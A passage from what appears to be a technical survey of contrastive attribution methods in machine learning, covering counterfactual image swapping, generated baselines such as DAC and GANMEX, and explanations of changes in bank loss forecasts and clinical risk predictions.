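Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, look for regions to swap. Their method takes a photograph $x$ that the model labels P and a photograph $y$ that it labels Q, and converts each into a grid of feature cells, $F(x)$ and $F(y)$, at the last convolutional layer. It then builds a hybrid of the two grids:

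$$F^* = (1 - a)\circ F(x) + a \circ \Pi F(y)$$

Here $\Pi$ rearranges the cells of $y$, so that a beak on the left of one photograph can replace a beak on the right of the other. The vector $a$ holds a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep. The goal is to change the prediction to Q with as few replacements as possible. Trying all combinations would take too long, so the method tests every one-cell replacement, keeps the one that raises the probability of Q the most, and repeats until the label changes. With a 7 by 7 grid, the first step requires testing 2,401 replacements.

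On CUB, Goyal and colleagues needed 7.4 swaps on average to change the label when they chose Q at random and 5.3 when Q was a similar species. The chosen regions lay on the bird 97% of the time. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, the best swap replaced the beak. The method also helped explain errors. In one photograph, the red spot on a red-winged blackbird's wing was barely visible, and the model mistook the bird for a bronzed cowbird. The best swap copied a red spot from another blackbird.

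These regions come with a test that heatmaps lack, since swapping them changes the model's output. But the swaps can mix unrelated parts. In one case, the best swap replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs, and overall the two regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore allow swaps only between regions that show the same part, and draw on several photographs of class Q at once. Their explanations matched parts 27% more consistently than a competing method's and were about ten times faster to compute. Work on swapping continues, partly because, as *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) points out, existing datasets already contain suitable second images, so none have to be generated.

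### A pair of maps with the roles reversed

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, avoid the search by combining attribution maps. Their example is a photograph of a cardinal, and the question is why the model doesn't label it a summer tanager. SCOUT computes three maps of the photograph: one for "cardinal", one for "summer tanager" and one for the model's confidence, which marks the regions that make the image easy to classify. It turns the tanager map into its complement by subtracting every value from the map's maximum, then multiplies:

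$$D_{P,Q}(z) = M_P(z)\,\Big[\max_{z'} M_Q(z') - M_Q(z)\Big]\,M_{\text{conf}}(z)$$

The result is high only where a region supports "cardinal", gives little support to "tanager" and makes the model confident. Suppose the body, the head and a branch score 8, 6 and 1 for "cardinal" and 8, 2 and 1 for "tanager". Subtracting each tanager score from 8 gives a complement of 0, 6 and 7. If the confidence map is 2, 5 and 1, multiplying the cardinal map, the complement and the confidence map gives 0, 180 and 7, so the head scores highest.

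SCOUT then repeats this on a photograph of a summer tanager with the roles reversed, multiplying the tanager map, the complement of the cardinal map and the confidence map. A threshold turns each product into a highlighted region, which shows what in each bird supports its own class but not the other. Here, the regions are mostly on the head.

SCOUT never compares the two photographs with each other, so the regions match only in their roles. Replacing the tanager photograph with a different one leaves the region on the cardinal exactly the same. In Goyal and colleagues' method, the second photograph can change the first one's region, but it often doesn't. Across different photographs of the same class Q, the best cell to replace agreed 78% of the time.

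Multiplication also has drawbacks. The products don't add up to the margin. The complement is zero wherever the map for Q peaks, so a feature that adds 20 points to P and 8 to Q scores zero if 8 is the highest value in Q's map. Subtraction would give it 12. The confidence map also doesn't always add information. One of the three confidence measures that Wang and Vasconcelos tried is the probability of the predicted class. If its map and the map for P come from the same layer, they are identical, and multiplying by both only squares the map for P. The best results came from a separate network trained to predict how hard an image is to classify.

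Wang and Vasconcelos compared SCOUT with region swapping on CUB, using the simple probability as the confidence measure and highlighting one grid cell per photograph. Precision measures how often the highlighted parts differ between the species. Part overlap is the Jaccard index of the body parts highlighted in the two photographs. They chose the other class either at random, as a beginner might, or by taking a smaller network's guess to represent the plausible alternative an expert would ask about.

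| Network and other class | Precision, swapping | Precision, SCOUT | Part overlap, swapping | Part overlap, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, random | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| VGG-16, plausible | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, random | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, plausible | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

SCOUT was more precise throughout, but the standard was lenient because Wang and Vasconcelos counted 80% of all combinations of a part and two species as real differences. A region almost anywhere on the bird therefore had a good chance of being counted as correct. Overlap was low for both methods. SCOUT's overlap rose to about 0.5 when it highlighted 10% to 20% of each image, but larger regions contain more parts and will overlap more by chance.

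The gain in speed is much clearer. SCOUT processed 26.5 images per second on VGG-16 and 78.5 on ResNet-50, while swapping processed 0.02 and 1.13. Wang and Vasconcelos describe SCOUT as 50 to 1,000 times faster. The gap depends on the size of the grid. VGG-16 had a 14 by 14 grid in this experiment, so each step of the search had to test 38,416 swaps, 16 times as many as for ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid. SCOUT needs only a few backward passes through either network.

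### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Both groups of researchers also tested whether their explanations help people learn. Goyal and colleagues recruited 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each of about six short sessions, a student practised telling two species apart on nine photographs, then took a test on five more without help. Students who saw the pair of regions after a mistake in practice scored 78.8% on the tests, those who saw a Grad-CAM map scored 74.3%, and those who learned only that they were wrong scored 71.1%. This is weak evidence, since the advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%.

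Wang and Vasconcelos reported a much larger effect. Students had to tell hooded warblers from Kentucky warblers, which people can't distinguish by colour alone. They first saw 20 photographs, and all of them answered "Don't know" every time. They then studied ten pairs of photographs with everything but the highlighted regions darkened, and answered 20 more questions, this time with only the two species as options. Mean accuracy was 95%, which Wang and Vasconcelos describe as a rise from chance level.

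However, students who studied the same kind of pairs with nothing darkened reached 77%, so much of the improvement came from seeing labelled examples. The highlighting accounts for the remaining 18 points. Its position clearly mattered, because students who saw random regions highlighted got only 60%. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because Wang and Vasconcelos tested only one pair of species and don't report how many students took part, either in 2020 or in their 2023 account of the experiment.

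### Training a model on the difference

Difference maps can also guide training. Saliency-guided training rewards a model for predicting the right label and for producing a class map that resembles the regions people consider important. It usually uses only the map for the correct class, so a model can make that map look better without changing how it decides. For the networks described at the start of this section, adding the same numbers $v_k$ to the weights of every class changes all class scores by the same amount. The predictions stay the same, but every class map changes by $\sum_k v_k F_k(z)$. This change cancels in $M_P - M_Q$, so it can't make the difference map look better.

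*Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) demonstrated the problem by training models to produce maps that highlight the edges of the image. In its examples, subtracting the map for the wrong class before any rescaling often recovered plausible regions, such as the area around the eyes in a face.

They then trained models to make this difference match the human maps, and compared them with models trained on the correct class's map alone. They measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Using the difference raised the score from 0.602 to 0.651 for detecting synthetic faces. The score fell slightly for abnormal chest X-rays, from 0.866 to 0.857, and for fake irises, from 0.786 to 0.770, though the iris results varied widely between runs.

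The average improvement on faces also did not hold for every image generator. The training set included fakes from the generator StyleGAN2. Scores rose by 0.07 to 0.09 on fakes from StyleGAN2 and three closely related generators, but fell on fakes from the other two generators tested. All three tasks had only two classes, so there was one wrong class to subtract. With 200 species of bird, developers would have to choose which other species to contrast with each photograph.

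## What is gained by generating the second image?

Comparing two photographs directly means subtracting them pixel by pixel, even though pixel 100 may show a wingtip in one and sky in the other. The resulting map mixes the difference between the classes with differences in pose, lighting and background.

A strip of four pixels shows this. One bright pixel is a dot, and two neighbouring bright pixels are a dash. A model scores "dash" by multiplying each pixel by its right-hand neighbour and adding the products, so every dot scores 0 and every dash scores 1, wherever they are. The table gives the maps for a dash on pixels 3 and 4 against each of two baseline dots. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give the same maps here.

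| Baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot on pixel 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dot on pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both maps are complete, but only the second shows that a dash is a dot with one more pixel. In the first map, three of the scores depend on the dot's position, even though moving a dot never changes the model's output.

The same thing happens with handwritten digits. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, used real sevens as baselines to explain why a network read a 1 as a 1, and shifted the 1 to different positions. Adding a stroke at the top left of a 1 turns it into a 7, so the marked area should move with the digit. When they averaged Integrated Gradients over the sevens, the marked area didn't move with the digit.

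Picking a more similar real image has limited benefit because, as Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) point out in *GANMEX*, images have so many pixels that even the nearest training image from the other class is usually far away. Averaging over many images doesn't solve this either, because the objects are in different places and the average tends towards a uniform picture.

The alternative is to generate the second image from the first. A generator changes the photograph until the classifier assigns it to the other class, and ideally leaves everything else unchanged. The two images are therefore aligned. A direct comparison gives zero to any pixel with the same value in both, so the unchanged background does not appear in the map.

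### Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals

*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a procedure, DAC, that also tests the maps it produces. DAC first translates a photograph $x$ that the classifier assigns to class P into a counterpart $\tilde{x}$ of class Q.

The translator is a cycle-GAN. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to produce images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. A cycle-GAN trains two generators, one for each direction between P and Q, and penalises them if translating an image and then translating it back fails to restore the original. It therefore needs no matched pairs of photographs. The classifier is not used in this training. Eckstein and colleagues run it on each counterpart afterwards and discard the pair if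 the probability of Q is below 0.8.

They then compute a map of the counterpart for the probability of class Q, $p_Q$, with the real photograph as its baseline. A threshold turns the map into a mask $m$, which covers the highest-scoring pixels. After filling small gaps in the mask and blurring its edges, Eckstein and colleagues copy the masked region of the real photograph into the counterpart:

$$x_H = m \circ x + (1 - m)\circ\tilde{x}$$

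If the mask covers what separates the classes, the classifier should predict P again for this hybrid. The gain is $p_P(x_H) - p_P(\tilde{x})$. Lowering the threshold step by step enlarges the mask, and the DAC score is the area under the curve of the gain plotted against the share of the image that the mask covers. If copying 10% of the pixels restores a probability of 0.9 and the rest of the image restores the last 0.1, the score is about 0.90. If the probability rises in proportion to the copied area, the score is 0.5.

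Eckstein and colleagues tried five attribution methods, each in its usual form on the real photograph alone and in a paired form that also uses the counterpart. They used four datasets:

- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.
- Synapses, electron microscope images of connections between fruit-fly neurons, which the network sorts by the neurotransmitter they release. Human experts can't do this from the images.
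- Disc-A, artificial images with an odd or even number of triangles.
- Disc-B, artificial images that contain two of three shapes, where the class is the missing shape.

In the table, the first number is the DAC score of the usual form and the second is that of the paired form.

| Method | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
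| Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| Input times gradient | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.95 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.88 |
| Pixel difference | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

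(DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens Grad-CAM with a finer gradient map.)

### What the pixel difference shows

The paired form won all 20 comparisons, but the pixel difference (second-to-last row) also did well, though it only subtracts the two images and doesn't use the classifier. It matched the best paired method on MNIST, and only paired Grad-CAM beat it on the two artificial datasets. With a second type of network, a ResNet, the pixel difference came first on MNIST with 0.83, while paired Grad-CAM got 0.44, slightly worse than a random map.

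In these cases the generator changed so little apart from the class that subtracting one image from the other was enough to show what separated the two predictions. Eckstein and colleagues explain the MNIST result by how sparse and simple the digits are.

On synapses, which are harder, DeepLIFT improved from 0.43 to 0.79, a gain of 0.36. The pixel difference alone reached 0.63, so 0.20 of that gain required no attribution method, and attribution added the other 0.16. Only DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients clearly beat the pixel difference. The other three paired methods scored between 0.62 and 0.65.

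Integrated Gradients can produce such an improvement because it computes each score by multiplying the pixel difference by an average gradient, so a large change in brightness gets a low score if the classifier ignores it. Eckstein and colleagues likewise warn against using the pixel difference as a map in general, because the size of a change in brightness doesn't usually match its importance.

### Does the score favour methods built on pairs?

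The test penalizes an ordinary attribution map for marking features that the two images share, which affects how the table should be read. Suppose the real digit is an 8 and the counterpart is a 3. An ordinary map of the 8 against a black image may mark all of its strokes, including those that the 3 shares. Copying the shared strokes into the 3 changes nothing but makes the mask larger, so the score falls. This doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong about why the image was classified as an 8, because the test measures how well the map identifies what separates the 8 from this particular 3.

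Eckstein and colleagues designed the two artificial datasets to show the advantage of using pairs of images. They say it is unclear what an ordinary map should mark when the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd. So the low scores of ordinary maps on these datasets are weak evidence that those methods explain a single prediction poorly.

The comparison between the paired methods and the pixel difference is fairer, since all of them use both images. It would have been useful to also test the difference of maps, with both images explained against the same black baseline. This method also uses both images, so it would have separated the benefit of having a counterpart from the benefit of using it as the baseline.

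A later study provides a test that doesn't depend on copying regions. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified six neurotransmitters with 87% accuracy per synapse. Ordinary maps had marked areas too large and variable to interpret, but with the paired version of DeepLIFT they found at least one visible difference between every pair of transmitters. They accepted a difference only if it appeared in both directions, for example if translating GABA into acetylcholine brightened the cleft between the neurons and the reverse translation darkened it.

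Annotators who didn't know the predicted transmitter then outlined the relevant structures in 222 real images of synapses that release GABA, acetylcholine or glutamate. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than the other two. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses and darker T-bars (dense structures where the transmitter is released) than acetylcholine synapses. All these differences were statistically significant. This is much stronger evidence than a high DAC score, because a generator's quirks can't alter real images. The comparison covers three of the fifteen pairs of transmitters. It establishes that the classes differ in these ways, but we still have to rely on the copying test to tell whether the classifier uses the differences.

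### Should the classifier help to make the counterpart?

DAC's cycle-GAN learns what distinguishes the classes in the training data, which may not be what the classifier relies on. *GANterfactual* (2022), a method for explaining medical images to non-experts, raises this problem. A plain cycle-GAN would explain a perfect classifier well, but a real classifier may ignore some of the features that define a class, and the generator will change those features too.

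Shih and colleagues therefore built the classifier into the training. GANMEX looks for a baseline that is close to the input, realistic, and a member of class Q in the classifier's judgement:

$$B_Q(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\Big(\lVert x - \tilde{x}\rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log p_Q(\tilde{x})\Big)$$

Here $R(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that $\tilde{x}$ is a realistic image. A single generator, adapted from StarGAN, approximates this baseline from the photograph and the desired class, so the method doesn't need a new generator for every pair of classes. Any attribution method that uses a baseline can use the generated image. To explain why a digit is a 0 rather than a 6, the generator turns the 0 into a 6 by keeping the C-shaped stroke, erasing the top right and closing the lower loop, and the map marks those changes.

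To test the maps against a known answer, Shih and colleagues used pictures of objects pasted onto scenes and treated every combination of object and scene as a class. If two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the map should mark the part that differs. The table gives the average absolute score in the shared area divided by the average absolute score in the area that differs. Lower is better, and 1 means the two averages are equal. All four columns use Integrated Gradients.

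| What differs | All-zero baseline | Nearest real image | Average over real images of the class | GANMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.610 | 0.459 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.074 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both rows. But when only the scene differed, its maps still gave the shared object slightly more weight per pixel than the scene, so even a generated baseline did not isolate the difference.

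Shih and colleagues also replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which should change any map that explains the classifier. With GANMEX, both the generated digits and the maps changed. With a similar GAN trained without the classifier, neither changed much. Those maps mostly showed what the generator had altered, much as a pixel difference would. DAC is partly protected against this, because most counterparts would presumably fail its 0.8 threshold if the classifier had random weights.

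They also trained on digits in random colours unrelated to the labels. Without the term that keeps the counterpart close to the input, the generator could turn a red digit into a green one of the new class. The round-trip penalty didn't prevent this, because a generator that always swaps red for green and back again restores the original perfectly. Eckstein and colleagues left the closeness term out of DAC because it competes with the goal of changing the class, and relied instead on a generator design that can easily leave an image unchanged.

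A classifier will often change its answer after a tiny, meaningless change to the pixels, and a search guided by its gradients tends to find such a change, known as an adversarial example. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, reduce this risk by searching among the compressed codes of a generative model instead of among pixels, so each step has to produce a plausible picture. They also credit the change to named attributes instead of pixels.

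### A path instead of a generator

Zhuo and Ge do without a generator. Their method, IG², takes a real image $r$ of the other class, but only as a destination inside the network. Starting from the photograph $x_0 = x$, it changes the pixels in small steps so that the network's internal representation $h$ approaches that of $r$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_{x_t}\lVert h(x_t) - h(r)\rVert$$

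The steps form a path whose endpoint is the baseline. IG² adds up the gradients of the original class's output along this path instead of along a straight line. Because the path starts at the photograph, the object's position in $r$ doesn't matter. In the test with the shifted 1, the marked area moved with the digit.

On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge measured how well each method's high scores matched regions known to be relevant, where 1 is perfect. IG² scored 0.805, compared with 0.666 for Integrated Gradients averaged over real images of other classes and 0.747 for the best competitor, a sampling method for Shapley values. IG² led on the insertion test (0.656 to 0.561) but was nearly tied with the averaged version on the deletion test (0.115 and 0.116). Its lead was also small for face attributes (0.795 to 0.788), and on maps of defects in silicon wafers another method scored slightly higher (0.863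 to 0.849).

The scores in an IG² map add up to the output at the photograph minus the output at the endpoint. They don't add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the real image $r$, so explaining that difference still requires a direct comparison. Nothing in the search for the endpoint enforces realism, although Zhuo and Ge argue that the endpoint stays close to real data. The search minimises only the distance between representations, using a procedure borrowed from adversarial attacks, and doesn't limit how much the image may change.

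### Costs, failures and newer generators

DAC needs a cycle-GAN for every pair of classes. Eckstein and colleagues trained 64 of them, each for about five days on one graphics card, or roughly 320 days of computing in total. The 200 bird species in CUB form 19,900 pairs, which would take about 270 years on one card. The classes also have to look fairly similar. Eckstein and colleagues doubt that translating an image of a mouse into one of a tree would produce a meaningful map.

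Dropping failed translations leaves some photographs without an explanation, and those that remain may not be typical of their class. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, where the generator learns only a few of the ways a class can look. If some magpies are recognisable by their white patches and others by their long tails, a generator that only adds white patches will never reveal the tails, and a high DAC score won't show that anything is missing.

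*Quantitative Attributions with Counterfactuals* (Adjavon, Eckstein and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor called QuAC, which keeps the copying test but changes the generator. Funke Lab's *Glossary* for the tool describes a conversion network that takes a photograph and a "style" and outputs an image of a given class. The style comes either from a real image of that class or from random numbers. A user can therefore retry a failed translation with a different style, and could find more than one way to turn one class into the other. According to Funke Lab's *QuAC* page, the method revealed previously unknown visual differences between synapses. The researchers also tested it on artificial images of cells with different levels of protein aggregation, where they knew the true differences.

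Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, loosen the restriction to similar classes. Schrodi and colleagues (2024) present a diffusion method that works with any classifier, and their examples include turning an alpine landscape into a coral reef. But when the classes are this different, most of the picture has to change, so the two images share much less.

For medical scans, Geiger and colleagues used diffusion to generate the healthy baselines that their theory calls for. They added noise to a patient's scan up to a fixed level, then removed it with a model instructed to produce a healthy scan. The classifier wasn't involved, which avoided the circularity of letting it shape its own baseline. They also tried a generator that uses feedback from the classifier. Across three medical datasets, both kinds of baseline gave more faithful maps than zeros, blurred scans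 or random training scans. Integrated Gradients with a generated baseline also did better than using the generated scan itself as the explanation, which agrees with the result for synapses.

Tests of the generated images usually don't identify which changes flipped the prediction. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), for example, reports how often a generated image flips the prediction and how closely it resembles the original. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) comes closer by measuring changes separately inside and outside the tumour when a GAN turns a brain scan with a tumour into a healthy one. The change score was 0.67 in the tumour and 0.33 in normal tissue, which suggests that the generator also altered tissue it should have left alone.

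## Why did a prediction change between two moments or two runs?

Two records of the same thing at different times mostly line up already, while photographs of two different birds need a generator to align them. A patient's chart has the same columns at one o'clock and two o'clock, and a bank that forecasts its losses in February and again in May uses the same kinds of input both times. In both cases, someone wants to know why the model's prediction changed.

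Large American banks regularly forecast their loan losses, both so that the Federal Reserve can check whether they could absorb the losses of a severe recession and to meet an accounting standard that requires lenders to recognise the losses they expect over the lifetime of their loans. Between two forecasts, the loans and the economic scenario change. The bank may also revise its models, its business assumptions and its overlays, which are manual adjustments to the models' results.

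*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how analysts usually separate these effects, using a procedure called a walk. Analysts start with all the inputs of the first run, replace one with its value from the second run, rerun the system and record how far the forecast moves. They repeat this with each remaining input until all the inputs come from the second run. The recorded changes always add up to the whole gap between the two forecasts, and every intermediate run uses a hybrid input, with some values from each run.

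The model can be one of the inputs to replace, so a walk can cover the case where a system gives a different answer after an update. Miller's definition of contrastive explanation allows for this case.

### The order of replacement

Suppose a bank forecasts its loan losses, in millions of dollars, as $F = ab$, where $a$ is the percentage of loans that default and $b$ is the amount lent, in hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank recovers nothing from defaulted loans. In the first run, $(a,b) = (1,2)$, so the bank expects to lose 1% of 200 million dollars, or 2 million. In the second run, $(a,b) = (3,4)$, so it expects to lose 12 million, which is 10 million more.

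Replacing the default rate first changes the forecast from 2 to 6 and then to 12, while replacing the amount lent first changes it from 2 to 4 and then to 12.

| Method | Default rate | Amount lent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, default rate first | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Walk, amount lent first | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients from the first run to the second | 6 | 4 | 10 |
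| Difference of maps, all-zero baseline | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Both walks accurately record what the system computed. They differ on 4 million dollars of the gap, which appear only when both inputs have changed, and each walk attributes that amount to whichever input changes last. An analyst who would rather blame the economy than the bank's own lending can therefore attribute the 4 million to the economy by replacing the amount lent first. The Shapley value splits the 4 million evenly. Integrated Gradients does the same here because the forecast is a product of the inputs.

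Methods that don't depend on order can still give different answers. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, study the related problem of dividing the gap between a forecast and the actual loss among the component models, which estimate such things as how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. These estimates multiply, so a walk again depends on its order. Besides the Shapley value, they adapt the Logarithmic Mean Divisia Index, a method common in energy economics that also doesn't depend on order. Its standard form divides the change in a product in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. In the example, the default rate tripled and the amount lent doubled, so the default rate would get about 6.1 million and the amount lent about 3.9 million, which is close to the Shapley result but not identical.

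### The cost of averaging over every order

With $k$ inputs there are $k!$ possible orders, but many of them pass through the same hybrids. Computing exact Shapley values requires running each hybrid only once, which takes $2^k - 2$ runs beyond the two the bank already has. Five inputs take 30 extra runs and ten take 1,022. If each run lasts an hour and the bank does them one at a time, the extra runs take just over a day for five inputs and six weeks for ten. A single walk through ten inputs takes nine runs.

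The Owen value reduces the number of runs by putting related inputs in groups and averaging only over orders that finish one group before starting the next. With twelve inputs in four groups of three, it needs at most 206 extra runs instead of 4,094. But Mei and Lin stress that it is a different rule from the Shapley value, so the scores can differ. For example, take $F = abc$, with all three inputs rising from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each input one third. If $a$ and $b$ form a group, the Owen value gives them a quarter each and gives $c$ one half. Because the grouping can change the scores, analysts should justify it and choose it before they see any results.

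Another way is to estimate the Shapley value by sampling some orders at random. Twenty orders of twelve inputs take no more than 220 runs. In every sampled order, the inputs' contributions add up to the whole gap, and so do their averages across orders. The usual completeness check will therefore pass however small the sample is, and analysts need a standard error for each input to see whether they have sampled enough. Pairing each order with its reverse helps. If inputs interact only two at a time, one such pair gives the exact Shapley values.

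Integrated Gradients takes even less computation, since the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but it works poorly for bank forecasts. Many risk models sort quantities such as loan balances into bands. The gradient is zero inside a band and undefined at its edge, so a balance that moves into a riskier band can raise the forecast but receive no attribution. The method also can't attribute a change to a new version of the program, because it needs intermediate points between the two things it compares, and two versions of a program have none.

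Even exact averaging fails when the inputs of the two runs don't correspond. Over a year, some borrowers repay or default and others take out new loans, so many loans in one file have no counterpart in the other. A new model may need columns that the old loan file lacks. An overlay that managers approved for one economic scenario may make no sense under another. Mei and Lin recommend merging such inputs into one block and replacing them together. The block then gets a single score, which doesn't show how much of the change came from each part.

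Mei and Lin compare the methods by their formulas, the compute they use and their requirements. They report no experiment, so it is unclear how much the methods would disagree about a real forecast.

### What changed since the doctor's last visit?

Hospital data are easier to match. A monitoring model might use the last 48 hours of a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate, every hour, the probability of an emergency such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A risk of 50% is reassuring if it was 90% earlier in the day, but alarming if it was 10%. An ordinary attribution map explains the current estimate of 50%, but not how it changed from the earlier one.

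*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) explains the rise in a patient's predicted risk rather than the risk itself. It uses Integrated Gradients with a baseline in which the patient's measurements have stayed the same since the doctor's last visit. Suppose a patient's temperature was 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9 degrees Fahrenheit at noon, one, two and three o'clock. To explain what changed after half past one, the baseline repeats the one o'clock reading, giving 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. It keeps the measurement times and changes only the values. This matters because worried doctors order more tests, so a model can learn to associate the tests themselves with danger.

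Hardt and colleagues also tried adding the results in chronological order, crediting each one with the change in predicted risk when it arrived. Time gives the results a natural order, but the risk estimates were noisy from one result to the next, so they trained the model to produce smoother ones.

An intensive-care doctor and two medical students then judged the three results that each method ranked highest for 40 alerts. They accepted 57% of those from Integrated Gradients, 52% of those from simple statistics on which results usually accompany death, 40% of those from the clock-ordered walk and 24% of a random selection. The first two figures are too close to separate the methods. The raters judged whether a result was a sign of deterioration, not whether the model had used it. One case shows the benefit of using the patient's own past. Integrated Gradients picked a diastolic blood pressure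 of 55, which might not call for urgent action alone, but the patient's pressure had been steady at 72 for hours.

### Crediting only the newest readings

*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) narrows the comparison to the latest hour. It runs the model once with the newest readings and once with those readings replaced by the last earlier values, then divides the difference between the two predictions among the new readings using Shapley values. To save time, it averages over 25 random orders of the readings. The sign of each score shows a doctor whether that reading raised or lowered the risk.

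This difference isn't exactly the change since the previous prediction, because the window has moved forward an hour and no longer includes the oldest reading that prediction used.

Tests of DeltaSHAP on MIMIC-III, a large collection of intensive-care records, removed up to a quarter of the new readings in order of importance and added up the changes in the prediction. DeltaSHAP scored 22.59 and the next best method 13.95, a lead of 62%. It took 0.02 seconds per explanation. On records from the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis challenge, the lead was smaller, 3.68 to 3.27. DeltaSHAP did not lead on every measure. On MIMIC-III, for instance, removing the readings ranked highest by a rival method called FIT lowered one measure of the model's accuracy slightly more than removing those ranked highest by DeltaSHAP.

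The test probably favours DeltaSHAP, because it "removed" a reading by replacing it with the previous value, which is also DeltaSHAP's baseline. When Kim and colleagues used zeros as the baseline instead, DeltaSHAP's score fell to 8.49, below six of the eight competing methods. Most of its lead therefore came from the choice of baseline.

Averaging over orders added very little. A single random order, which is the same as a bank analyst's walk, scored 22.14. The newest readings evidently interacted too weakly for their order to affect the ranking much.

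DeltaSHAP assigns no attribution to earlier measurements. If a drop in blood pressure three hours ago affects the prediction only now, it will not appear in the explanation.

### Turning two predictions into one function

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, score every reading in both windows instead. Let the model $f$ read a window of $W$ hours, and let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the earlier and later moments. They define a wrapper function

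$$g(x_{T_1-W+1},\dots,x_{T_2}) = f(x_{T_2-W+1},\dots,x_{T_2}) - f(x_{T_1-W+1},\dots,x_{T_1})$$

The function $g$ takes one long stretch of data, runs the model on the later and earlier windows, and subtracts the earlier output from the later one. Because $g$ has a single output per class, a method built to explain one prediction can also explain $g$. Kim and colleagues adapted 14 existing methods to this task, ten of them without modification. By default, they explain the class whose probability rose the most, and they require the two windows to overlap.

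For some methods the wrapper is unnecessary. If a method is linear in the model and uses a fixed baseline, the map of $g$ is the map of the later prediction minus the map of the earlier one. Applying Integrated Gradients to $g$ with an all-zero baseline therefore subtracts one map from the other rather than comparing the two windows directly. A hospital can then reuse each hour's map for any pair of hours.

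Subtracting maps doesn't work for attribution methods that aren't linear. Dynamask, for example, searches for a mask that marks the readings a prediction depends on. If blood pressure gets the highest possible value in both masks, its score after subtraction is zero, even if a fall in blood pressure caused the whole rise in risk. On MIMIC-III, Kim and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring readings one at a time and added up the changes in $g$. The total was 0.00014 when the scores came from subtracting Dynamask maps and 0.01172 when they came from applying Dynamask directly to $g$.

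A method can also violate completeness by changing its baseline. GradSHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines, lost completeness when Kim and colleagues applied it to $g$. They restored it by running GradSHAP on the two windows separately with a shared baseline and subtracting the results.

### New, retained and dropped readings

When the maps are complete and share a baseline, the change in the prediction splits into three sums. Writing $\phi_t^{\text{late}}$ and $\phi_t^{\text{early}}$ for the scores that the reading from hour $t$ gets in the two maps, the split is

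$$f_{\text{late}} - f_{\text{early}} = \sum_{\text{new}} \phi_t^{\text{late}} + \sum_{\text{retained}} \big(\phi_t^{\text{late}} - \phi_t^{\text{early}}\big) - \sum_{\text{dropped}} \phi_t^{\text{early}}$$

A toy model multiplies the last two hourly readings. The readings at hours 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the model outputs 2 at hour 3 and 8 at hour 4. The first three rows of the table use Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline.

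| | Hour 2 (dropped) | Hour 3 (retained) | Hour 4 (new) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map at hour 4 | – | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Map at hour 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Difference of maps | −1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| SWING | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

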